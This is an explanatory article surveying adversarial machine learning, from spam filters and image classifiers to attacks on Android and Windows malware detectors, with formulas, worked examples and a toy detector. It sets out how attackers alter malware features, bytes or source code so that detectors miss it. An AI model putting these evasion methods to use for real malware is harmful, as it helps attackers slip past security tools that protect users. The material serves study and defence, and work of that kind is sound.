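# Adversarial machine learning from images to software: Android apps, binary files, API calls and source code

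## What is an adversarial example, and how does a classifier read a program?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong output, although the correct output has not changed. The best-known examples are images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions altered images that led vision models to label stop signs as speed limit signs. Programs can be adversarial examples too. For instance, a developer might alter a malicious phone app so that a malware detector labels it harmless, even though it still does the same damage. The correct label is still "malicious".

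Malware detection adopted machine learning because signatures could not keep up with new malware. Signatures, which anti-virus products relied on, are hand-written rules that each match a small family of malicious programs. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that signatures usually miss new malware even when it works like the old. Millions of new samples appear every day. A model that learns from examples might generalise to malware that signatures miss, but attackers can also target the model itself.

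### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A malware detector of this kind is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It does not work on the program directly. A procedure called the feature mapping first turns the program into a feature vector, a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The model computes a score $f(x)$ from that list, and the program counts as malware if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum:

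$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Training means choosing the weights so that known malware scores high and known harmless ("benign") software scores low.

Two rates describe how well the classifier works. The detection rate is the share of malicious programs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign programs it flags by mistake. Lowering $t$ can raise both rates but never lower them, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when one class is rare. *Adversarial Patterns* (Bhusal and Rastogi, 2022), a survey of attacks on Android detectors, reports 95.04% accuracy for a small linear detector trained on a collection of 12,000 benign and 550 malicious apps. A rule that called every app in that collection benign would be right 95.6% of the time.

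The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack but gets wrong afterward. If a detector flags 940 of 1,000 malicious apps, and an attacker alters those 940 so that 470 go undetected, the attack success rate is 50% and the detection rate drops from 94% to 47%. Including the 60 apps that the detector had already missed would inflate the success rate to 53%, because the attack did not cause those errors.

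### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input at test time without altering the training data or the model, for example by editing a malicious app until a phone's scanner passes it. Adversarial examples, as the term is used here, belong to this category. In a poisoning attack, the attacker makes the model faulty before it is finished, by inserting or altering training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters. For example, an attacker might upload hundreds of mislabelled apps to a collection that a vendor will use to train its next scanner.

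Bhusal and Rastogi ran a small evasion attack on their own detector. Its features were zeros and ones, and they allowed only changes from 0 to 1, which correspond to adding things to an app, not removing them. At each step they chose the next feature using the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input moves the score fastest. For a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so the attacker looks for absent features with strongly negative weights and switches them on. Twelve such changes cut the classification accuracy by half. The attack changed only feature vectors, though, and it may not be possible to build a working app that matches a given vector.

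How much the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and, in NIST's definition, its training data. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for testing a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just verdicts. Many studies of software assume an intermediate level of knowledge, which NIST calls grey-box. A typical grey-box attacker knows which features a detector extracts and has similar training data, but does not have the model's weights.

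### What an Android package contains

Android apps travel as APK files. An APK is a ZIP archive, and Android Developers' *Reduce your app size* lists its contents:

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| AndroidManifest.xml | the app's name, version, access rights and referenced libraries |
| classes.dex | the app's compiled code, in the format that Android's virtual machine executes |
| resources.arsc | compiled resources such as text strings and styles |
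| res/ | other resources |
| assets/ | further files that the app can load |
| lib/ | native code compiled for particular processors |
| META-INF/ | signature files |

Only the manifest is mandatory.

A criminal might add code to a copy of a popular game so that it sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. FakeInstaller, the most common malware family in the DREBIN detector's dataset, worked this way. A detector can inspect such an app's files without running them (static analysis), or run the app in a controlled environment and record its behaviour (dynamic analysis). The two methods produce different vectors from the same game.

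### The app as zeros and ones

DREBIN is a static detector light enough to run on a phone. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, collected eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest:

- the hardware that the app requests, such as a camera or GPS;
- the permissions that it requests;
- the names of its components, such as its screens and background services;
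- the intents that it listens for, an intent being a message that announces an event such as the end of start-up.

The other four sets come from the disassembled code. Two of them consist of API calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system or a library for a service. One holds the calls that Android guards with a permission, and the other holds calls that often occur in malware, such as those that read the phone's identity number. A third set holds the permissions that the code actually uses, and the fourth holds every network address in the code. Half of DREBIN's sets thus come from code, though later authors, including Bhusal and Rastogi, sometimes describe it as a list of permissions.

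The strings found across all the apps made up roughly 545,000 features. Each app becomes a vector with one position per feature, holding 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if not. The doctored game has a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS, a 1 for telephony hardware, and zeros nearly everywhere else. The weights come from a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Because absent features add nothing, the score is the sum of the weights of the features that are present. For FakeInstaller, Arp and colleagues report the five largest contributions: 1.12 for a call named sendSMS, 0.84 for the SEND_SMS permission, 0.57 for telephony hardware, 0.52 for a second call that sends text messages, and 0.50 for permission to read the phone's state. Together they add 3.55 to the score. The detector can use these contributions to show a user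 which features led to a warning.

DREBIN detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1% in a test on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. Arp and colleagues considered that rate acceptable, although the ten commercial scanners in their comparison had rates between 0% and 0.3%. The average American smartphone had about 41 apps in 2012, so a 1% rate means roughly two false alarms for every five phones. DREBIN also could not reliably detect the Gappusin family, whose members mainly download other malware and so contain few suspicious features themselves. These misses are ordinary errors rather than adversarial examples, because nobody had altered the apps to fool DREBIN.

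Researchers still use DREBIN's features. *DRMD* (2025), a study of detection over time, describes a version reduced to the 10,000 most informative features as the standard representation in Android malware research. The features still have the limits of static analysis, which can miss code that the app fetches while running. It can also miss strings and calls hidden by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to make it hard to read without changing its behaviour.

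### The app as raw bytes

DREBIN relies on strings that people chose as important. MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, instead takes the file's bytes as input. They built it for Windows executables, not APKs, but the design works for any file format. For Android, Bhusal and Rastogi describe a related approach that converts the manifest and classes.dex into a grey-scale or colour image and passes it to an image-recognition network.

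*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes how MalConv reads a file of up to two megabytes. The network fills shorter files with a padding symbol and cuts off longer ones. It then replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers learned during training. Using the byte's own value, from 0 to 255, would be misleading because bytes 65 and 66 would appear nearly the same. The network divides the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 learned filters to each window. Each filter detects a pattern and gives a high number where that pattern occurs. The network keeps only the largest number that each filter produces across the file. A final layer turns the resulting 128 numbers into a probability $f(x)$, and the file counts as malware if $f(x)$ is 0.5 or above, a rule given in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018).

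Keeping only the maximum suits executables for two reasons. Windows programs can hold their parts in almost any order, so a pattern's position is not very informative. And when someone hides malicious code in a normal program, most of the file is harmless, so an average over all windows would obscure the few that matter. This choice matters for attacks because at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes out of two million, set the values that reach the last layer. A new window anywhere in the file can displace one of them if a filter responds to it more strongly.

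Raff and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives benign and malicious files equal weight. After training on 400,000 files, MalConv reached 88.1% on a test set from public sources and 89.6% on one from an anti-virus company. With about two million training files, the figures rose to 94.0% and 90.9%. These results are not comparable with DREBIN's 94%, because the platform, data and measure all differ. About 58–61% of the windows that mattered to MalConv's classifications were in the header, the structured block that describes the rest of an executable, while others were in code, data and resources. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes later work that applied raw-byte networks to PDF files and replaced the filters with transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

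Byte-level models have particular trouble with packed programs. A packer compresses or encrypts most of a program, which then unpacks itself when it starts, so the bytes on disk reveal little of the code that will run. Malware authors use packers to hinder analysis, but many legitimate developers use them too, so a model that treats all packed programs as malicious will raise false alarms.

### The app as a record of API calls

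Once the doctored game is running, it has to send Android a request to send the text message, however well its author has hidden the code. Dynamic analysis tries to detect that request. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) ran each app for two minutes in an emulator, a software imitation of a phone. An automatic tool pressed buttons and opened menus while a profiler logged the methods the app called. *Moirae* then kept only the calls on a list of system APIs and recorded their order and frequency around each event on the screen.

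An emulator's record of API calls differs from DREBIN's API features even where the call names are the same. DREBIN enters a 1 if a call appears anywhere in the code, including code that never executes. The emulator's record contains only the calls the program made while running, in order and with repetitions. A model can take either this sequence or a vector of its call counts as input.

Running apps takes far longer than scanning files and can miss some of their behavior. Two minutes of automatic tapping may never reach the screen that triggers the payment, and some malware hides its malicious behavior when it detects an analysis environment. Context also matters. Zeng and colleagues note that a call that sends a text message is normal in a messaging app but suspicious after a deceptive prompt.

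### The app as source code

An APK contains compiled code, but a decompiler can reconstruct an approximation of the source, and some recent detectors give that text to a language model. Models also work on original source code, for tasks such as finding security flaws or suggesting function names. Source code can be an adversarial example too. For instance, someone could rewrite a flawed function so that the flaw remains but the model no longer reports it.

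A classifier can read the line `if (count > limit) stop();` as a sequence of tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language: `if`, `(`, `count`, `>`, `limit`, `)`, `stop`, `(`, `)`, `;`. A syntax tree shows how these tokens fit together. Its top node is an if-statement with two branches: a comparison, with `count` and `limit` beneath it, and a call to `stop`. Renaming `count` to `c7` throughout the program changes tokens and the label on a leaf of the tree, but not the tree's shape or the program's behaviour. A model that has learned to rely on informative names may still classify the program differently.

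### Concept drift

Detectors also fail when no attacker is targeting them. Concept drift is the change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, as developers adopt new libraries, Android adds new APIs, and malware families come and go. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, representing each app by static features, by behaviour recorded in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and by the graph of which functions call which. The paper reports F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and most of what it flags is malware. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 91.6 on static features when the training and test apps came from the same period. The average fell to 40.3 when there was a gap in time between them, and to 35.7 when the gap was longer. On recorded behaviour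 the corresponding scores were 85.2, 34.7 and 25.3, so using this data did not prevent the decline. Results varied widely between pairs of years, with a standard deviation of about 32 points for the 40.3 average.

DREBIN's 94% does not reflect this effect because Arp and colleagues split apps from August 2010 to October 2012 at random, so the detector could train on apps newer than some of those in its test. Drift also makes attacks harder to measure, since a detector may miss a malicious app merely because the app is recent. To attribute a miss to evasion, a researcher has to run the same detector on the original and modified versions of the app.

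## Did adversarial machine learning begin with images?

Researchers were attacking spam filters in 2004, before the work on images that is usually described as the start of adversarial machine learning. Bhusal and Rastogi give the usual history in their survey of Android detectors, saying that the field started with image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet) and then moved on to APK files, source code and API calls. Many current methods do come from image research, but a 2013 paper had already used one algorithm to attack both handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call the belief that the field started in 2014 the field's primary misconception. Biggio has a stake in the matter as first author of the 2013 paper, but the publication dates support him. Bhusal and Rastogi also mention the spam attacks later in their survey.

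### Spam filters

A Bayesian spam filter judges new messages by how often their words have appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Spammers began trying to evade these filters almost as soon as they became common. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) thought spammers could succeed only by adding more words typical of legitimate mail or using fewer words typical of spam. They were trying both, but his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

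John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a Bayesian filter called POPFile at a conference at MIT in 2004. Both are evasion attacks, despite the name "Bayesian poisoning". In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recalls that one failed and the other worked but was impractical. The failed attack added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. For the other, he sent a single user 10,000 messages, each with a hidden remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. He then trained a second filter on the results, which found a small set of words that could get spam past the first. An attacker would have to repeat all this for every recipient, and the attack fails if the recipient's email program does not load remote images.

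Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into a formal game. They studied naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features of a message as independent of each other within each class. Its score is the log-odds that the message is spam (+) and not legitimate (−):

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

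Each word raises or lowers the message's score by a fixed amount, much as each feature does in DREBIN. Every change the attacker could make has a cost and a gain, where the gain is how much the change lowers the score. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes whose gains add up to the distance between the message's score and the threshold, and sends the altered message only if the cost is less than the profit from getting through. Suppose a message scores 3 above the threshold. Misspelling its most suspicious word gains 2 at a cost of 3, because the advertisement becomes harder to read, while adding either of two harmless words gains 1.5 at a cost of 1. The attacker adds both harmless words, for a total gain of 3 at a cost of 2, and leaves the suspicious word unchanged.

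The filter can then compute how such an attacker would alter each message and classify it accordingly. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, this approach greatly outperformed a standard filter. They also explain that methods for handling concept drift are not enough here, because those methods do not allow the change in the data to depend on the classifier, and spammers change their messages because of the filter.

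Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the filter completely. In their 2005 paper *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by reverse engineering. They measured the attacker's effort as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, $a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$, where $x^a$ is the message the attacker would ideally send. Biggio and Roli count this work among the pioneering black-box attacks. In a separate study that year, Lowd and Meek found that adding random words to spam did not help it get past a naive Bayes filter, but adding words more common in legitimate mail did. Retraining the filter stopped every attack they tried.

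Images entered this history in 2005, when, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. Other security systems had similar problems. Fogla, Lee and colleagues (2006) disguised malicious network packets to resemble a network's normal traffic, and the first ad hoc attempts to evade statistical malware detectors date from 2004–2006. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a general classification of attacks on machine learning, which already separated attacks at training time from attacks at test time.

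### PDF files and handwritten digits

By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and many hoped that nonlinear ones would be harder to evade. In a nonlinear classifier, such as a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the effect of a feature depends on the input's other features. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of this kind for malicious PDFs in 2013, and their most aggressive attack on it succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a nonlinear one, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector could resist stronger attacks.

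An attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient can guide an attack on a nonlinear classifier too. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, used it to solve this problem:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ \hat g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original malicious input, $\hat g$ is the classifier's score or the attacker's estimate of it, and $d_{\max}$ limits how far the input may move. The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient, returns to the nearest permitted point if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. It pushes the score as low as possible because a defender could lower the threshold slightly and catch an input that scores just below it.

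The first test used 28 × 28 pixel images of digits. A linear support vector machine trained on 100 of them learned to distinguish 3s from 7s, and the attack changed a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7. The result hardly looked like a 7 to a human. Biggio and colleagues then added a term, which they called mimicry, that rewards similarity to known members of the target class. With this term, the altered image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

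The second test used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs. PDF files can contain JavaScript and even binary programs, and keywords mark the types of objects in a file. Each feature counted how often one of about 100 keywords appeared. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts ($x\ge x^0$). With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%, the linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. The RBF classifier was harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust than either, but mainly because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack. With the mimicry term, the attack succeeded much more often.

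The attacker did not need the real classifier either. Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in model, or surrogate, on 100 files labelled by the target classifier, a fifth as many as the target had learned from. Without mimicry, attacks computed on the surrogate worked almost as well as those computed on the target. All the attacks altered keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to produce a PDF with the desired counts, but warned that other ways of turning files into features would be harder to reverse.

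Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack in 2014 to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Xu and colleagues (2016) replaced gradients with a genetic algorithm, which makes many random variants of a file, keeps the most promising and varies those again. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, describes it as a black-box attack that edits the file itself, both inserting and deleting objects. The survey calls it the only attack of its time that considered removing objects. It needs a lot of computation and many queries to the detector, so an attacker with limited time or queries may not be able to use it.

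### Imperceptible changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". The paper appeared online in December 2013 and at a conference in 2014, hence the usual starting date. It asks for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{label}(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

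The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1). Because the exact problem is hard, Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label $l$. This loss falls as the network becomes more confident in that label. They then searched for a weight at which the label changed.

The method worked on every image tested, for every network. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise did much less damage than these targeted changes. A network still recognised 51% of digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it misread every adversarial digit, all of which were still legible. The changes also transferred between models. Adversarial digits made for one classifier produced error rates between 2% and 87% in five others, depending on the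 pair.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a linear model is enough to produce this effect. Let the score be the weighted sum $w^\top x$, and let the attacker move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The score changes most if every pixel moves in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the change is

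$$w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|=\varepsilon mn,\qquad \eta=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$$

An image of 100 × 100 pixels has $n$ = 10,000. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, an attack that moves each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white, shifts the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0. Changing a single pixel from black to white would shift it by only about 0.01. If each pixel moved up or down at random by the same 0.02, most of the effects would cancel, and with equal-sized weights the typical shift would be about 0.02. The attack is a hundred times as effective because all 10,000 changes push the score the same way.

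For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method makes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the correct label $y$, so the step moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits. The method is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, and training on them cut the network's error rate against this attack to 17.9%.

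### Stronger attacks and broken defences

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for small changes and built a more careful attack for each of three common ways to measure them:

- $L_0$ counts the changed pixels;
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images;
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

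In the example above, moving 10,000 pixels by 0.02 gives an $L_0$ of 10,000, an $L_2$ of 2 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.02. The attacks look for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$D(x,x+\delta)+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here, $D$ is the chosen distance, $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The function $f$ stays positive as long as another class scores higher than $t$, and a larger $\kappa$ requires $t$ to lead by a wider margin. The constant $c$, chosen by binary search, balances the two goals. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$ and found that the best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss earlier work had suggested most often.

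Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. In earlier tests, this defence had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but theirs succeeded on 100% of images. Like the neural networks in the PDF experiment, the defence had been tested only against attacks too weak to break it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

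$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer part is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the average loss low even so. For the attack they used projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient-sign steps of size $\alpha$:

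$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted set $x+S$. For example, if no pixel may change by more than 0.02, the projection reduces any larger change to 0.02. The 2013 algorithm also alternated gradient steps with a return to the permitted region, so Biggio and Roli describe such attacks on deep networks as an independent rediscovery.

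Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different adversarial examples, but the final losses for each image were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands this one should withstand other gradient-based attacks. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still classified over 89% of MNIST digits correctly, but only 46% of CIFAR images. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that there could be rare, more damaging examples that gradient methods do not find.

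### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in small "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits. Later authors linked these pockets to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This explanation does not depend on anything specific to deep learning, so it also fits the spam filters of 2004. Carlini and Wagner found some support for it. On 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, the raw score for the target class rose almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

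Bhusal and Rastogi describe two other explanations. Tanay and colleagues objected that some linear classifiers resist such perturbations, so linearity alone cannot be the cause. They blamed decision boundaries that lie too close to the data, perhaps because of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the problem to the data, arguing that a classifier trained for accuracy uses any feature that helps it predict the label, including features that an attacker can easily change. This would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since different models trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features.

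The PDF results fit this last account well. The keyword that the attack added most often to evade the linear classifier is found mainly in legitimate files. It helped the classifier sort ordinary PDFs, but anyone could add it to a malicious file without making the file less harmful. Researchers have not settled on one explanation, and the accounts partly overlap, since a model can be nearly linear and also give weight to fragile features.

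### Why did images take over?

The results on images surprised researchers. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what networks learn, and expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the object or its background. Security researchers already assumed that someone would try to fool their classifiers, but it was a new puzzle for computer vision researchers that a network could recognise objects well and still fail on a photograph that looked identical. By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli could count more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years.

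Images were also convenient to work with. MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet gave researchers common test data, Carlini and Wagner published their code, and Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks in public challenges. Pixel values vary almost continuously and the neural networks that classify them are differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient. The resulting vector is already an image, and a reader can compare it with the original to confirm that the correct label has not changed.

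The focus on images also encouraged the idea that an adversarial example must differ only slightly from the original. Biggio and Roli consider this the main misconception about evasion attacks. Minimal changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker usually wants the model to be confidently wrong and will change as much as the application allows. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring how performance falls as the permitted change grows, as Biggio and colleagues did for PDFs in 2013.

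Attacks on malware detectors continued throughout this period, including the PDF work of 2014 and 2016. From 2016, researchers also began using gradient methods from the image literature against neural networks that classify programs. Grosse and colleagues attacked a network trained on DREBIN's features, two papers attacked MalConv in 2018, and others soon misled models of source code by renaming variables. Software remained a small part of the field. By a 2020 count, over 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning had appeared in six years, and roughly 40 of them dealt with malware.

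## Why do image attacks not carry over directly to software?

An attack on an image is finished once the gradient has led to suitable pixel values, because those values are already an image. The same procedure on DREBIN's features produces a list of zeros and ones, and the attacker still has to build a working app that matches it. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the numbers that the model computes with, from problem-space attacks, which change the real object, such as an app or a PDF file. Most attacks in the literature worked in feature space, where an attacker can change a number without knowing how to repair an app.

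Results in feature space can mislead defenders. Berger and colleagues tested retrained Android detectors against problem-space attacks. Detectors retrained on feature-space attacks improved less than those retrained on problem-space attacks, and sometimes did not improve at all. The gap between the two was as large as 96%.

### Pixels and program features

A digital image is a grid of pixel values, and nearly all image classifiers take that grid as input. Programs have no standard representation. DREBIN uses strings, MalConv uses bytes and *Moirae* uses a log of calls, so a change that affects one detector's input may not affect another's. Appending bytes to a file, for example, changes the input of a byte-level network but leaves a list of permissions unchanged. Bhusal and Rastogi point out that this gives attackers a lot of freedom in what they edit.

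Defenders also have some freedom, since they choose what the detector reads. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that experts should address adversarial examples when they design the features, rather than rely on the model alone. Its baseline has only 40 features, while EMBER, a common feature set for Windows programs, has several thousand. Choosing safe features is hard, though, because an attacker can change almost any static feature by adding useless sections or calls to the program.

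Pixel values are also nearly continuous, so an attacker can move 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each and let the small effects add up. A DREBIN feature is either 0 or 1, and the smallest possible change to it is also the largest. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, give the version of the fast gradient sign method that attackers use on such features:

$$x'=\text{round}\Big(\Pi_{[l,u]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y))\big)\Big)$$

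The projection $\Pi$ keeps every feature between its lower limit $l$ and its upper limit $u$. With a step of $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, an absent feature moves from 0 to 0.25 and rounds back to 0, so the attack changes nothing. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.6, every absent feature that has a positive gradient and that the attacker may add rounds to 1. No step size switches on just a few of them. Some attacks avoid this by switching on only the absent feature with the largest gradient, then recomputing the gradient.

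The gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change. In a linear model, the effect of a full step from 0 to 1 is the feature's weight, but a neural network's score can fall and then rise again along the way. Li and colleagues add that finding the best set of discrete changes is NP-hard even for linear models, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The linear problem is easy if all features are equally hard to change and can change independently, because the attacker only has to sort them by weight.

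Pixels can change independently, but program features often cannot. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the example of adding an API call to a program. The call needs valid parameters and the code it depends on, which can add further features. Removing features is also risky. Berger and colleagues note that deleting a sensor from a malicious app may damage the app and disable its malicious activity.

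### A toy detector

A small example shows how these dependencies can spoil an attack. Suppose a linear detector has a bias (a fixed starting score) of −0.4, labels an app malicious if its score is positive, and uses five features:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| SMS permission | +1.2 |
| Access to contacts | +0.8 |
| Network permission | +0.3 |
| Advertising library | −0.9 |
| Camera screen | −0.9 |

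A malicious app has SMS permission and access to contacts, so it scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.6. In feature space, the attacker switches on the two features with negative weights, which lowers the score to 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the detector would classify the app as benign. But one of those features is an advertising library, which has to download its advertisements. The real app must therefore also request network permission, which adds 0.3 and raises the score to 0.1, so the detector still catches it.

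Pierazzi and colleagues call features like this network permission "side-effect features". They change only because the altered program has to remain valid. These changes need not follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score.

The same edit can have different side effects in different apps. Adding the advertising library would not change the network permission feature in an app that already had that permission. Side effects can also overlap. Suppose the attacker could also add a map library, which has a weight of −0.4 and needs network permission too. Adding only the map library to the original app would lower the score by just 0.1. Adding it after the advertising library lowers the score by the full 0.4, from 0.1 to −0.3, because the app already has the permission.

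*DroidBreaker* (2026), which presents attacks on Android detectors, uses a similar three-feature example to show why an attacker limited to one change has to count the side effects. Its method records which features each edit affects and adds up the effects. This can give a feature the value 2, for example if a library requested a permission the app already had. A projection then brings the feature back into the permitted range.

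The toy detector also shows why the distance between two vectors is a poor guide to whether modified software still works. Removing the SMS permission changes only one feature, but it stops the malware from sending paid messages. Adding the advertising library, the camera screen and the network permission changes three features, and the malware works as before. A limit on distance helps to preserve the correct label for images, but researchers working on software more often limit which features may change and in which direction.

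### From program to vector and back

In mathematical terms, the feature mapping is a function

$$\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X}\subseteq\mathbb{R}^n,\qquad \varphi(z)=x$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the problem space, the set of real objects, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature space, the set of vectors. An attacker who has found a good vector needs to go the other way, from $x$ to $z$. For software there is usually no inverse function that does this, for two reasons.

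Many programs can have the same feature vector. For example, if a developer reorders an app's code, DREBIN will still find the same strings. *Sharing FANCI Features* (2021) estimates how common such overlap is among internet domain names, which are much simpler than programs. FANCI detects domain names generated by malware. There are about 3.55 × 10<sup>402</sup> possible names of 4 to 253 characters, and on average about 10<sup>337</sup> of them could share each of FANCI's feature vectors.

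Other vectors match no program. In the toy example, no working app has the advertising library without network permission, so the vector that scored −0.2 does not describe a real app. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that read API calls, notes that not every point in its feature space corresponds to a valid executable. MalConv has the same problem with single bytes. It represents each byte as a list of eight numbers, but only 257 such lists stand for a byte or the padding symbol, and a gradient step will almost always produce a list that is not one of them.

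*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023), a study of models that compare compiled code, describes the inverse feature-mapping problem, which is that it is not always possible to obtain an object with a given feature vector. An attacker needs only one matching program, so the existence of many would not be a problem if there were a reliable way to construct one. Whether the attacker can get around the problem depends on how programs are mapped to feature vectors, and there are three cases.

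The mapping from objects to feature vectors is invertible when each vector corresponds to exactly one object. This is true of images when the features are the pixel values themselves. The attacker can follow the gradient and round the result to the available brightness levels to get an image.

**The mapping is differentiable but not invertible.** A deep network computes internal features from an image, and nobody can in general recover the exact image from them. But the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects each feature and combine this with the gradient of the attack objective $f$, a number that the attacker wants to lower:

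$$\nabla_z f(\varphi(z))=\left(\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x f(x)$$

The result tells the attacker how to change the pixels directly, so there is no need to invert anything.

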